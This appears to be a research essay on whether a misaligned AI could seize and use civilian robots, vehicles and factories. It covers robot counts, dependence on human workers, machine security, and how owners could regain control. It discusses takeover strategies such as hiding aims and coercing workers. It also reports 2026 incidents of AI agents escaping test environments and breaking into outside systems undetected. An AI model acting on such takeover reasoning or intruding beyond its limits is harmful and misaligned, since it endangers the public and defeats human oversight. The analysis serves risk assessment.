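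All these estimates assume willing owners and investors. Binder writes that once AI could automate production, "capital would flood in". *The Industrial Explosion* relies on people to help build the first robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats a robot payback time of under six months as a conservative guide to growth, because outside money could expand the stock of robots faster than their own earnings could. Binder's reply about regulation depends on the same desire for wealth, which he expects will make governments give way.

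A misaligned AI could benefit from all of this if people trusted it, as they do in Shulman's scenario where the AI waits. Once people recognised it as hostile, investors would have strong reason to withdraw, suppliers could stop deliveries, and armies might bomb its factories. It would also have to use part of its output for defence. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months if nobody attacked it. An AI that revealed its aims early would have to begin with the machines it could keep control of and the workers it could pay or frighten into helping.

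## The case that machines still depend on human workers

In a conversation published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026, Cotra and Lee largely discuss how many human workers an AI would need, and for how long. Lee, who has reported on robots for years, expects them to become much more sophisticated but doubts that this will remove people from the work.

Lee predicts that companies will mostly buy specialised machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, because these are cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than humanoids. People would still carry parts to the arm, repair it when it breaks, or unload self-driving trucks. He expects automation to take over 95 to 99% of a typical physical job, with companies hiring people for the rest and expanding the whole system.

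If machines did 99% of the hours in every job, each worker could support 100 times as much production as before. But an assembly line would still stop if the worker who brings its parts went home. Owners have little reason to automate that last task if a person does it cheaply. An AI that seized their machines would therefore still depend on people for tasks that it would have automated if it had designed the system itself.

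Lee also argues that the remaining tasks are too spread out for a small team to handle. His examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable, and moving through crawl spaces to connect it. If the AI needs a material from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do the work that machines can't. A modern economy makes a huge range of products from many different inputs, so these jobs together require a lot of people.

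Lee also argues that working machines take a long time to spread. Six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that brought people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of reliability, repairs, human labour and thin profit margins. He expects Waymo to take years to replace most taxis, because factories and regulatory approvals take time even when the software works. After someone builds a humanoid with all the abilities of a person, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to make the first 100 million to a billion affordable ones.

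Starship is only one company, and thin margins would not matter to an AI trying to survive. But they would affect which robots it could take over, because people install robots only where they are profitable.

### The forecasts and the number of people

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, and she wrote in her January essay that it might exist within five. Lee finds it hard to put a number on his view, but he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

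Part of the disagreement is about whether the humanoid robots sold today are the start of a trend. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that a robot's body was as good as a person's and production doubled every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably once manufacturing takes off, but replied that nobody would buy large numbers of a robot that had to go back to the factory every week.

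The answer also depends on how many robots would be needed. Suppose manufacturers made 10,000 adequate humanoids this year and doubled production annually. Ignoring breakdowns, the number in existence would pass 10 million in the tenth year and 100 million in the fourteenth. Cotra speaks of millions of machines, many of them specialised, so ten years might be enough. Lee's larger numbers would take longer, even if this doubling started today.

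Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population, and Lee agrees, though neither offers a count. Clara Collier, who moderated, said a count would be hard to make because chips and power plants depend on so much of the rest of the economy. Cotra wants researchers to map everything that goes into producing AI, work out what people and robots each do, and track how many people could die without affecting the AIs.

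They disagree more about how far the number could fall. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the physical work with only thousands of people helping them. Lee expects that even a society run by AI would need tens of millions of people, though he later says he isn't sure whether it would be millions or hundreds of millions.

### Cotra's replies

Cotra's main answer to the problem of scattered tasks is a general-purpose robot, which would remove the need to build a different machine for every mine and crawl space. In her account, programmers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods, and then language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. She expects physical work to follow the same path, with robots that can handle mining, construction, repairs and tasks they have not seen before. The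 analogy is weaker than it might appear because, as Davidson and Hadshar note, data on physical tasks is scarce and expensive to collect.

Lee raised the problem of unwritten expertise, particularly in chip plants. Cotra replied that companies will have a strong financial reason to train AI on the most valuable of these skills, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn others from textbooks and by trial and error. She adds that AI companies and their suppliers will hurry to automate their own operations, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology worked. Such a short delay is plausible for a chip plant, where a lost day is very expensive, but less so for a remote mine that supplies many industries.

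Cotra's reply about numbers matters more for a takeover. An AI that needs tens of millions of people needs something like a functioning society. If it needs only thousands or hundreds, she says, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes a serious concern. The AI would need few sympathisers, and guarding a few thousand captives is much easier than policing a country. Lee's point about geography still applies, because a thousand helpers in one city could not work in a mine on another continent.

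### AI-directed human labour

An AI could also direct human workers without seizing any machines. Cotra and Lee's image of workers with earpieces and cameras resembles the first stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe for Forethought. In that stage, workers wear sensors, such as phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI gives each of them specific advice in real time. The AI also uses the data to improve how whole factories run and to coordinate large projects as they change.

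This stage comes first because it requires better AI but not better robots. Lee also thinks it could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, and a summary of their note says this could happen within a few years. They multiply three rough factors:

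| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Average workers become as productive as the best | about 2 times |
| Average firms become as well run as the best | about 3 times |
| People leave office work for manual work | about 2 times |

The product is 12, which they round to 10. To support the gain from better workers, they cite studies in which a firm's best workers are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average, and note that US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. The figure for firms compares top firms with the average. They give no source for the last factor, only their judgement that it "could easily be another 2X". They say AI might push workers beyond the best of today's, at a pace that would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt.

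The factors probably overlap, because the best firms may owe some of their lead to hiring the best workers. Those firms may also have better machines, which advice through an earpiece can't supply. If a plant has no spare welding stations, doubling its welders won't double output unless it can add another shift. If AI achieved only half of each gain, multiplying the factors would give 4.5 instead of 12. That would still be an enormous change, but the estimate is too rough to show that it would happen.

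It also assumes willing workers and cooperative companies. A hostile AI might get neither, though it could hide its aims. Workers have capable hands, and many already know the equipment. An AI that paid them would not have to break into a fleet operator's system, and no owner would be trying to switch its workforce off. But workers can quit or tell someone what they have noticed.

### AI systems as employers in 2026

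Some AI systems already hire people, on a small scale. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), in April the startup Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs had already leased the premises, blooloop reports, and Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose the staff. It hired two full-time workers, but they are legally employees of Andon Labs with guaranteed pay, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

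Luna was better at recruiting workers than managing them. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* says Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while navigating a contractor platform's country menu. Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, which legally required a human notary. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. By then it had lost track of the lateness rules in its staff handbook, and The Star reports that it acted only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory and consider whether the employee was a good fit.

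Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm run by another agent, Mona. According to the company's account, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and the baristas put its oddest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

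Davidson and Hadshar describe an arrangement in which the AI knows more than the worker and corrects mistakes, but at the café the workers corrected the AI. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, Andon Labs' co-founder, told a Fortune conference that the agents do better in simpler businesses. When about 25 Fortune journalists gave one agent dozens of requests at once, it lost several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Even a modest factory would have far more happening at once. However, these agents are improving quickly, and Andon Labs went from a vending machine to a staffed café in about a year.

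Other agents can hire strangers through RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires a person gains that person's ability to drive, move objects and deal with others face to face, and calls the subject under-researched. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention, noticed that supplies were low and paid someone to deliver beer.

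The site has attracted many more workers than jobs. It claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). In the best count of the work on offer, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found 303 active postings on 20 February, with a median payment of $25 per worker. The site's home page advertised 12,049 jobs, but the researchers think that figure counts openings rather than postings, since one posting can seek hundreds of people.

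About a third of the postings came through software connections of the kind an AI agent would use, but people can use those connections too, so Mehta and Deshkumar do not claim that AI agents wrote all of these postings. Posters had marked 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of these showed no worker hired. More than nine in ten postings allowed remote work, so they are weak evidence about physical labour. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* called the site "probably just a gimmick".

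So an AI with money can find people and pay them for an errand. Neither the shops nor the website has tested whether it could direct a few hundred strangers in repairing a power station. But workers might not know who was giving the orders. In its own data, RentAHuman labelled every posting made through a software connection as coming from a human. JURIST notes that the agents usually act for a company or developer, so in practice someone is normally responsible for the request.

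### What would happen to seized machines without their workers

If Lee is right, an AI that seized machines but lost their human workers would be strongest in the first hours. Robotaxis could still drive, warehouse robots could still move shelves, and factory arms could keep working through the parts already on the line. Production would then stop wherever it needed a person, for example to unload a truck or clear a jam. The stoppages would have many small causes, so fixing one would often expose another. Machine breakdowns would cause more stoppages over time.

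Seizing more machines would not remove an AI's dependence on workers. An AI with 10,000 factory arms and no one to supply them with materials could produce less than an AI with 100 arms and a willing crew. Owners might not have to recapture a factory if they could persuade its staff to stay at home. An AI that understood this would try to keep workers in place by hiding the takeover, paying them well or threatening them, so it would need the means to persuade or coerce them from the start.

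The prediction is about production. Hijacked vehicles or a blackout could still do serious damage in a day. The prediction would be weaker if companies bought humanoids in large numbers. Lee says that even humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable, perhaps after people had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. He says a rapid rise in their numbers would be a sign that he was wrong.

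## How many civilian machines exist and how fast their number is growing

Applying Lee's test, a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, requires counts of machines, as does checking the premise that enough useful machines already exist for an AI to seize. The most relevant count is the operational stock, the number of machines in working use at a given date. Most published figures are for yearly sales or production, which leave out older machines that still work and include new ones that nobody uses.

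The best count of machines in use covers factory robots and comes from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body. It published its results for 2025 in September 2026 in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, also from the IFR, covers sales of service robots, such as warehouse carriers and floor cleaners. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the yearly production of five kinds of robot. The figure of 8,000 robotaxis that news reports often repeat comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which published it in *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of its Global EV Outlook of 20 May 2026. *Is China Cooking Waymo?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives an older count of driverless delivery vans.

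| Machine | In use | Added in 2025 | Growth | Main countries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robots | 5 million (2025) | over 600,000 installed | stock up 9%, installations up 11% | China, US, Japan | IFR |
| Professional service robots | no count | almost 250,000 sold | sales up 24% | no breakdown | IFR |
| Service robots for transport and logistics (part of the row above) | no count | 117,500 sold | sales up 21% | no breakdown | IFR |
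| Household robots | no count | 34.2 million sold | sales up 37% | no breakdown | IFR |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuums | no count | 33 million made | production doubles in 42 months | no breakdown | Denain and Rivière |
| Drones of all kinds | no count | 16 million made | production doubles in 33 months | no breakdown | Denain and Rivière |
| Four-legged robots | no count | 81,000 made | production doubles in 10 months | China leads production | Denain and Rivière |
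| Humanoids, all sizes | no count | 16,000 made | production doubles in 6 months | no breakdown | Denain and Rivière |
| Robotaxis | 8,000 (2025) | over 4,000 | fleet more than doubled | China, US | IEA |
| Driverless delivery vans | over 6,000 (end of 2024) | no count | no figure | China | ChinaTalk |

The rows overlap. Most household robots are also wheeled robots, for example, so adding up the column would count millions of vacuum cleaners twice.

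### Factory robots

At 9% a year, the stock of factory robots doubles in about eight years. Past growth has been a little faster, at over 10% a year, since the IFR reports that the stock has more than doubled in seven years. Binder, Davidson and Hadshar calculate doubling times of one year, but for an economy that has already automated its factories.

Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian news report on the same data, gives more exact figures of 5.08 million robots in use and 603,000 installed. A 9% rise to 5.08 million means the stock grew by about 420,000. The other 180,000 or so new robots, about three in ten, replaced old ones that left service.

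The IFR expects factories to install 655,000 robots in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If old robots keep leaving service at the 2025 rate, the number in service would reach about 7 million by the end of 2029. The forecasts may be somewhat low, since a year earlier the IFR predicted 575,000 installations for 2025, about 5% below the actual number. Even if installations ran 10% above forecast every year to 2029, the number in service would reach only about 7.4 million. An AI that waited until then would find perhaps 50% more factory robots than in 2025.

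Even in highly automated countries, workers far outnumber robots. The IFR reported in November 2026 that the world's manufacturers have 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, or one for every 66 people. South Korea has the most, with 1,066, or one for every nine people. This fits Lee's view that factories use robots for some tasks and people for the rest, although a few plants run with very few workers.

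These density figures are less reliable than the stock figures. In June 2026 the IFR reported that South Korea had 1,220 robots per 10,000 workers. Korean factories install about 30,000 robots a year, and nothing suggests that they scrapped a large share of their machines, so the later drop to 1,066 probably reflects a change in the data on robots or workers.

### China's share

China installed 354,000 factory robots in 2025, 59% of the world total. The United States came next with almost 38,500, followed by Japan, South Korea and Germany. Together these five countries installed about 80% of the new machines. IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) put China's stock at 2,027,000 in 2024, more than two-fifths of the world's. In May 2026 the IFR said this was about 4.5 times the stock of Japan, which ranked second. The European Union had about 712,000 robots in 2025,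 according to Таралеж, up from about 390,000 ten years earlier.

China's stock of industrial robots doubled between 2021 and 2024 but is now growing more slowly. The robots installed in 2025 equalled about 17% of the existing stock, so even if no old ones had left service, doubling at that rate would take more than four years. IFR's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) forecasts that the Chinese market will grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029.

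Makers of electronics and electrical goods, cars, and metal and machinery bought more than 70% of China's new robots. Metal and machinery firms, which matter most for an AI that wanted to make more machines, increased their purchases by 44% to 78,700 robots.

An AI that could reach machines only in the United States and Europe would miss most of the world's new factory robots. Their concentration in China would help an AI in one respect, since Denain and Rivière note that suppliers, assemblers and customers there sit in the same manufacturing clusters. But it would also put one government in charge of defending a very large share of the machines.

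### Warehouse and household robots

Transport and logistics robots, which move goods, made up 47% of the professional service robots sold in 2025. Hospitality robots came second, most of which guide visitors, display information or let someone attend remotely through a screen. Cleaning robots came third. Much of the other 53% could do little for an AI that needed to produce goods.

The IFR bases these figures on a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry, so the true number sold in 2025 is probably higher than 250,000. The sample changes every year, and the federation strongly discourages comparing one report with another, so sales from successive reports can't be added up to estimate how many machines exist.

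Individual operators own many of these robots. Amazon had hundreds of thousands in 2025, more than the IFR's suppliers sold for transport and logistics that year.

Household robots are far more numerous, but most are vacuum cleaners. The number of robotic lawn mowers has been growing by over 300% a year, according to Denain and Rivière. Neither can lift a box or turn a screw, so a hundred million of them would add almost nothing to an AI's ability to produce goods.

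### Robotaxis

The IEA reports that the world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in about 20 cities. The market research firm Berg Insight counted 6,500 at the end of that year (Malinga, 2026, *Robotaxi market accelerates towards $159bn*). Neither organization explains the difference. One possible cause is that the counts differ in whether they include cars that have a safety driver on board or are used only for testing.

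Company figures from mid-2026 are higher. Mediafax's *Europa se deschide pentru taxiurile fără șoferi*, a Romanian version of a report by the news agency AFP, lists about 3,000 driverless taxis each for Waymo and Baidu's Apollo Go, 1,700 for Pony.ai and 1,000 for WeRide, or about 8,700 across the four companies.

Waymo had about 3,000 cars in February 2026. By October it had roughly 4,000, according to Stumpf (2026), *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, or 4,000 to 4,500, according to Herger (2026), *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*. At 4,000, the fleet had grown by a third in eight months. Stumpf also relays a Semafor report, based on people familiar with Waymo's plans, that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. To meet that plan, Waymo would have to double its fleet about every six months, with the first doubling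 in little more than two months.

Some places have official registers, but these don't show how many machines are in use. On 11 November 2026, the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis, up from 739 a month earlier, and 1,297 from Waymo (Tesla Mag, 2026). The register covers cars that each company is allowed to run without a driver in Texas, and Tesla Mag, a French site, warns that a registered vehicle may not be in service. The register also doesn't show where the cars operate, how many rides they give or whether a safety worker is on board.

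Waymo may have far more cars registered in Texas than in service. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleets by city at the start of September: more than 300 cars in Austin, 100 in Dallas, more than 50 in Houston and a few dozen in San Antonio. That is roughly 500 cars in the four cities, compared with 1,297 on the register ten weeks later. Waymo may have added many cars in between, but it may also have registered cars well before it put them to work.

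Bloomberg estimated that San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix together had more than 2,600 Waymo cars, about 70% of the company's cars in the cities for which Bloomberg gave a number. An AI that commandeered every Waymo car could cause trouble in the cities where Waymo operates, but most of the United States has no robotaxis.

Forecasts of robotaxi numbers over the next decade vary widely. The IEA cites estimates of 700,000 to 3 million in 2035 and expects them to be limited to 40 to 80 cities. Malinga reports that Berg Insight forecasts 1.53 million in 2036, which would mean the number doubles about every 17 months for 11 years. Mediafax reports that Goldman Sachs expects around 6 million.

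Ordinary cars with some automation are already far more common. The IEA estimates that around half of the new cars sold in 2025 had systems that could control both steering and speed. Down To Earth's *Electric vehicle sales projected to reach 23 million globally in 2026* (2026) reports that electric car sales passed 20 million in 2025, a quarter of the market. That implies total sales of about 80 million cars, roughly 40 million of them with such systems. These cars need a driver who is ready to take over, and most of the systems work only in certain conditions, mainly on highways. They count as vehicles that an intruder might be able to interfere with, but not as vehicles that an AI could send across a city by themselves.

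### Vans, trucks and drones

ChinaTalk reported that more than 6,000 driverless delivery vehicles were working in over 100 Chinese city zones by the end of 2024. That figure is about two years old, and companies were expanding quickly at the time. In the United States, companies such as Nuro were still running pilots on public roads. The country also had an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 sidewalk delivery robots, but these are much simpler machines.

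Driverless trucks began commercial work on US public roads in 2025. The IEA expects them to spread first on routes between large depots, where driving is more predictable than in cities. A truck can carry much more than a robotaxi, but a person or machine has to load and unload it. The IEA lists this as an additional challenge for driverless freight, since passengers can get in and out by themselves.

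The 16 million drones made in 2025 include toys, camera drones and weapons as well as delivery aircraft. Denain and Rivière do not count these uses separately, but they note that the war in Ukraine pushed production of small piloted attack drones above 2 million a year. The total is therefore a poor guide to the size of the fleets run by Wing and its competitors. Delivery drones would be only a small part of it unless companies had bought millions of them.

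### Humanoids

Estimates for humanoids in 2025 differ by more than a factor of two. Denain and Rivière give about 16,000 made, while the IFR gives about 7,000 sold. The IFR counts only full-size robots, taller than 140 centimetres, sold for commercial and professional work. It leaves out robots for research and entertainment, which make up most of the current market, according to Denain and Rivière. The IFR's figure is the better guide to how many of the year's humanoids an AI could use to operate the tools in a human workplace.

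Not all of those 7,000 were doing useful work. Some were collecting data to train AI models, and carmakers that are testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten, according to Таралеж. The IFR says most current applications are specialised and often need a person to control the robot remotely.

Even so, growth is very fast. If humanoid production doubled every six months, it would reach about 64,000 in 2026. Bank of America expects about 90,000 deliveries in 2026 and 1.2 million humanoids by 2030, Таралеж reports. These are forecasts, and the bank may also be selling investments in humanoids.

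Denain and Rivière extended each production trend to 2031 and arrived at about 75 million humanoids, 24 million four-legged robots, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These seem to be running totals of all the robots made by then. If production of wheeled robots started at 33 million a year and doubled every 42 months, it would be only about 108 million a year in 2031, but the total made over all the years would be roughly 600 million. The figures are therefore too high as estimates of how many robots will be working, since many of the older vacuums and drones will have broken.

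Denain and Rivière call the humanoid figure "much more speculative" than the others. Production started from almost nothing, and going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Demand for humanoids for research and marketing may also disappear before demand for useful work replaces it. The trend would require about 66 million humanoids a year by 2031, close to the number of new cars sold worldwide today.

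Their analysis of parts gives another reason for doubt. Each major joint in a humanoid needs a reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Planetary reducers are one of the three main types. The world makes about 3 million of them a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so humanoid makers could build only about 500,000 robots a year even if they bought the entire supply. At the present rate of growth, they would reach that limit around 2028.

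Denain and Rivière expect reducer makers to at least double their output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030. They also estimated how many humanoids could be made if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand became almost unlimited, using wartime production as a guide. US output of fighter planes grew by a quarter each year before Second World War demand arrived, then nearly tripled each year. They concluded that the world could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think that more than 15 million would need things to go unusually well.

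These estimates assume human managers and workers, so they describe how many robots people might build for an AI to seize later, as in Shulman's scenario where the AI waits. They also assume the robots become useful, which Cotra and Lee dispute. If they became useful by 2027, Cotra's millions of machines could exist in the early 2030s. Lee's 100 million would take much longer, even at 10 million a year.

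### How many machines could do useful work

Very few of the machines in these counts are at once mobile, strong and able to do many kinds of work. The millions of factory arms are fixed in place, and the tens of millions of small drones and robot vacuums can barely carry anything. Robotaxis and delivery vans can move heavy loads, but there are tens of thousands at most. Humanoids come closest to being all three, but manufacturers have made only tens of thousands.

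Counting machines also means assuming that every one is available. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars in California completed about 51,000 rides a day in September 2026, but drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Cars have to drive to the next customer, and some of that empty driving would still be needed if an AI were using them to move cargo or workers. The number of trips a fleet can make is therefore a better measure of its usefulness than the number of cars.

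Factory robots are useful mainly as part of a complete production line, which may need dozens of arms with different tools. An arm that paints cars in Germany can't replace one that welds them in China. An AI that controlled a random 30% of the world's factory robots might not have a single complete supply chain.

A misaligned AI that waited would have more machines to commandeer, but some types would grow in number much faster than others. Between 2025 and 2030, the number of factory robots might grow by half, while robotaxis could go from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Useful humanoids could go from almost none to millions if their abilities improve quickly.

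## How well civilian machines are defended, and how fast owners could regain them

More robotaxis and humanoids would help a misaligned AI only if it could take and keep control of them. To produce goods, it would need the machines for months, but their owners would start trying to get them back as soon as they noticed the takeover.

### Civilian and military defences

Armed forces protect major weapons in several ways at once. Most civilian machines have only some of these protections, and usually weaker versions.

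| Defence | Major weapons | Civilian machines |
|---|---|---|
| Guards | Soldiers, fences and patrols | Locks, cameras and sometimes private guards; robotaxis drive on public streets |
| Human crews | Crews operate most weapons, and a US nuclear launch takes at least two people | Software starts most movements, and a few remote staff may oversee thousands of machines |
| Authorisation codes | Many US nuclear warheads will not arm without a code | Company passwords and digital keys |
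| Isolation from networks | Separate military networks, though drones need radio or satellite links | Fleets need mobile or internet connections; some factories keep their controllers offline |
| Legal security duties | Military law and secrecy rules | Strict for large grid operators, light for most home robots |
| Who notices misuse | Crews, guards and commanders | Owners, customers, police and passers-by |

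The gap between military and civilian defenses is widest for nuclear weapons, because an intruder who got into a military network would still need a crew to obey. The gap is narrower for armed drones, and it would shrink further if governments built the automated armies that worry Shulman. Military defenses have weaknesses too. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that Defense Department testers routinely found serious cyber vulnerabilities in weapon systems under development. In August 2007 a US Air Force crew mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours.

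Defences vary even more among civilian machines. Large power companies in the United States must meet cybersecurity standards, and carmakers that sell in the European Union must monitor their vehicles for attacks. Makers of household robots have had far fewer security duties, although the EU is phasing in requirements for connected products in general. Activant Capital, an investment firm, claims that most robot makers do not recognise the term CVE, the standard label for a publicly known security flaw.

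Passers-by can be good at noticing misuse. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that on 6 November a Waymo car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. A video of it spread widely on social media within days. A hijacked fleet on public streets would also be hard to hide, while a hijacked warehouse with few staff might go unnoticed for longer. An AI that had entered a company's servers but not yet moved any machines would be even harder to notice.

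### What security tests found

Researchers have easily taken over commercial robots. Recorded Future describes a demonstration in which they took control of a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree in about a minute and made it move. At a security conference in Shanghai, hijackings spread from one robot to others nearby, including some that nobody was using. An AI that relied on this kind of spread would need a hijacked robot near every new target, so it would gain much more by controlling the manufacturer's servers.

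Activant Capital reports that strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several US cities, drove them through people's homes and shouted obscenities through the speakers. The hijackings lasted until the owners cut the power. The vacuums were poorly defended, but anyone in the room could shut them off.

The most relevant test for factories comes from Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes an isolated laboratory that stood in for a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices and real industrial controllers. AI models achieved all eight of the company's goals, and in the last test they took over a robot arm and moved it. One model got from the edge of the network to the control systems in just over 16 minutes. Some defences slowed the models. One controller at first rejected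 a stop command, and on one run a local setting prevented a motor from being started remotely. The models had to wait for human approval before taking any physical action, so the test measured whether they could gain control but not whether they could keep it while people tried to stop them.

By late 2026, the best AI models could also break into some well-protected simulated networks without human help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, calls its hardest simulation Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, although the designers had not deliberately included a way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours,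 and the institute regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and no human team defended the network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

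Zero Energy imitates a company's office network and contains no industrial machines. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes a smaller AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. However, AISI notes that its simulations of this kind have no defenders and give the model network access at the start.

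### The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

AI agents also entered real systems without permission in 2026. In the most serious known case, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks when hundreds of them escaped the test environment. From 11 to 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports California's allegation that some agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

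Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. OpenAI said the agents' actions were an unintended result of trying to solve the test. By that account, they were not carrying out a plan to gain power, but an agent with such a plan could have used the same access.

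On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public health spending broke into an Australian government website that holds Medicare statistics, then reached three other government systems. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that OpenAI took almost three months to tell the Australian government, and later said that agents had affected dozens of outside parties by bypassing security controls or causing other problems. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that by September, Anthropic had found a fourth case of its model entering other organisations' systems without authorisation.

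India's national cybersecurity agency found that none of the Indian organisations affected by AI agents' intrusions had detected them. The agency learned of the intrusions because AI developers came forward, according to Yeni Şafak's *India's cybersecurity agency says AI agents breached its computer systems*. Some organisations were breached again within days because they had not fully fixed the flaws.

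California sued OpenAI on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

None of these incidents is known to have involved physical machines; the agents reached servers, websites and databases. The lawsuit mentions power grids only as something future attacks might affect, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell told an audience in November that loss-of-control events had "so far" occurred in cyberspace. IBTimes UK reports that investigators found technical faults behind that month's outages at the US aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, which had set off speculation about rogue AI. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*,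 from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that most AI systems can still do little to physical objects, but that AI insiders will be harder to find than human ones.

The incidents therefore support the claim that an AI could get into a fleet operator's servers, and they suggest that the operator might not notice for days. They provide much less evidence about what would happen once the machines began to move.

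### How owners could regain control

An owner who discovered a hijacking could start by cancelling the digital keys and staff logins that the AI was using. Machines and servers usually recognise each other by such keys, so the machines should then reject the AI's orders. This would fail if the AI had taken over the system that issues the keys or had altered the machines to accept its own keys.

The owner could also cut the machines' connection. A mobile network company can disconnect a fleet's SIM cards, and a technician can unplug a factory's outside line. Warehouse robots that depend on a central coordinator would soon run out of instructions, though a coordinator inside the building might keep them going. Robotaxis might not stop, because they drive themselves, and their behavior would depend on the software the AI had left on board.

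A fleet operator can usually order all of its vehicles to stop, as long as it still controls the servers that send the order. If it doesn't, cutting the power is the most dependable remedy. Somebody can open a circuit breaker at a factory, or the utility can disconnect the site, and neither step depends on the hijacked software. Cars and mobile robots would keep running until their batteries ran down, but the owner could switch off their chargers. Staff could also use the emergency stops on the machines.

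A Waymo outage gives some idea of how long owners take to restore a robotaxi fleet when nobody is attacking it. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire blacked out about a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo's cars can cross a junction without working lights, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that replies were delayed and cars stalled in the road. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended the service and resumed it a day later.

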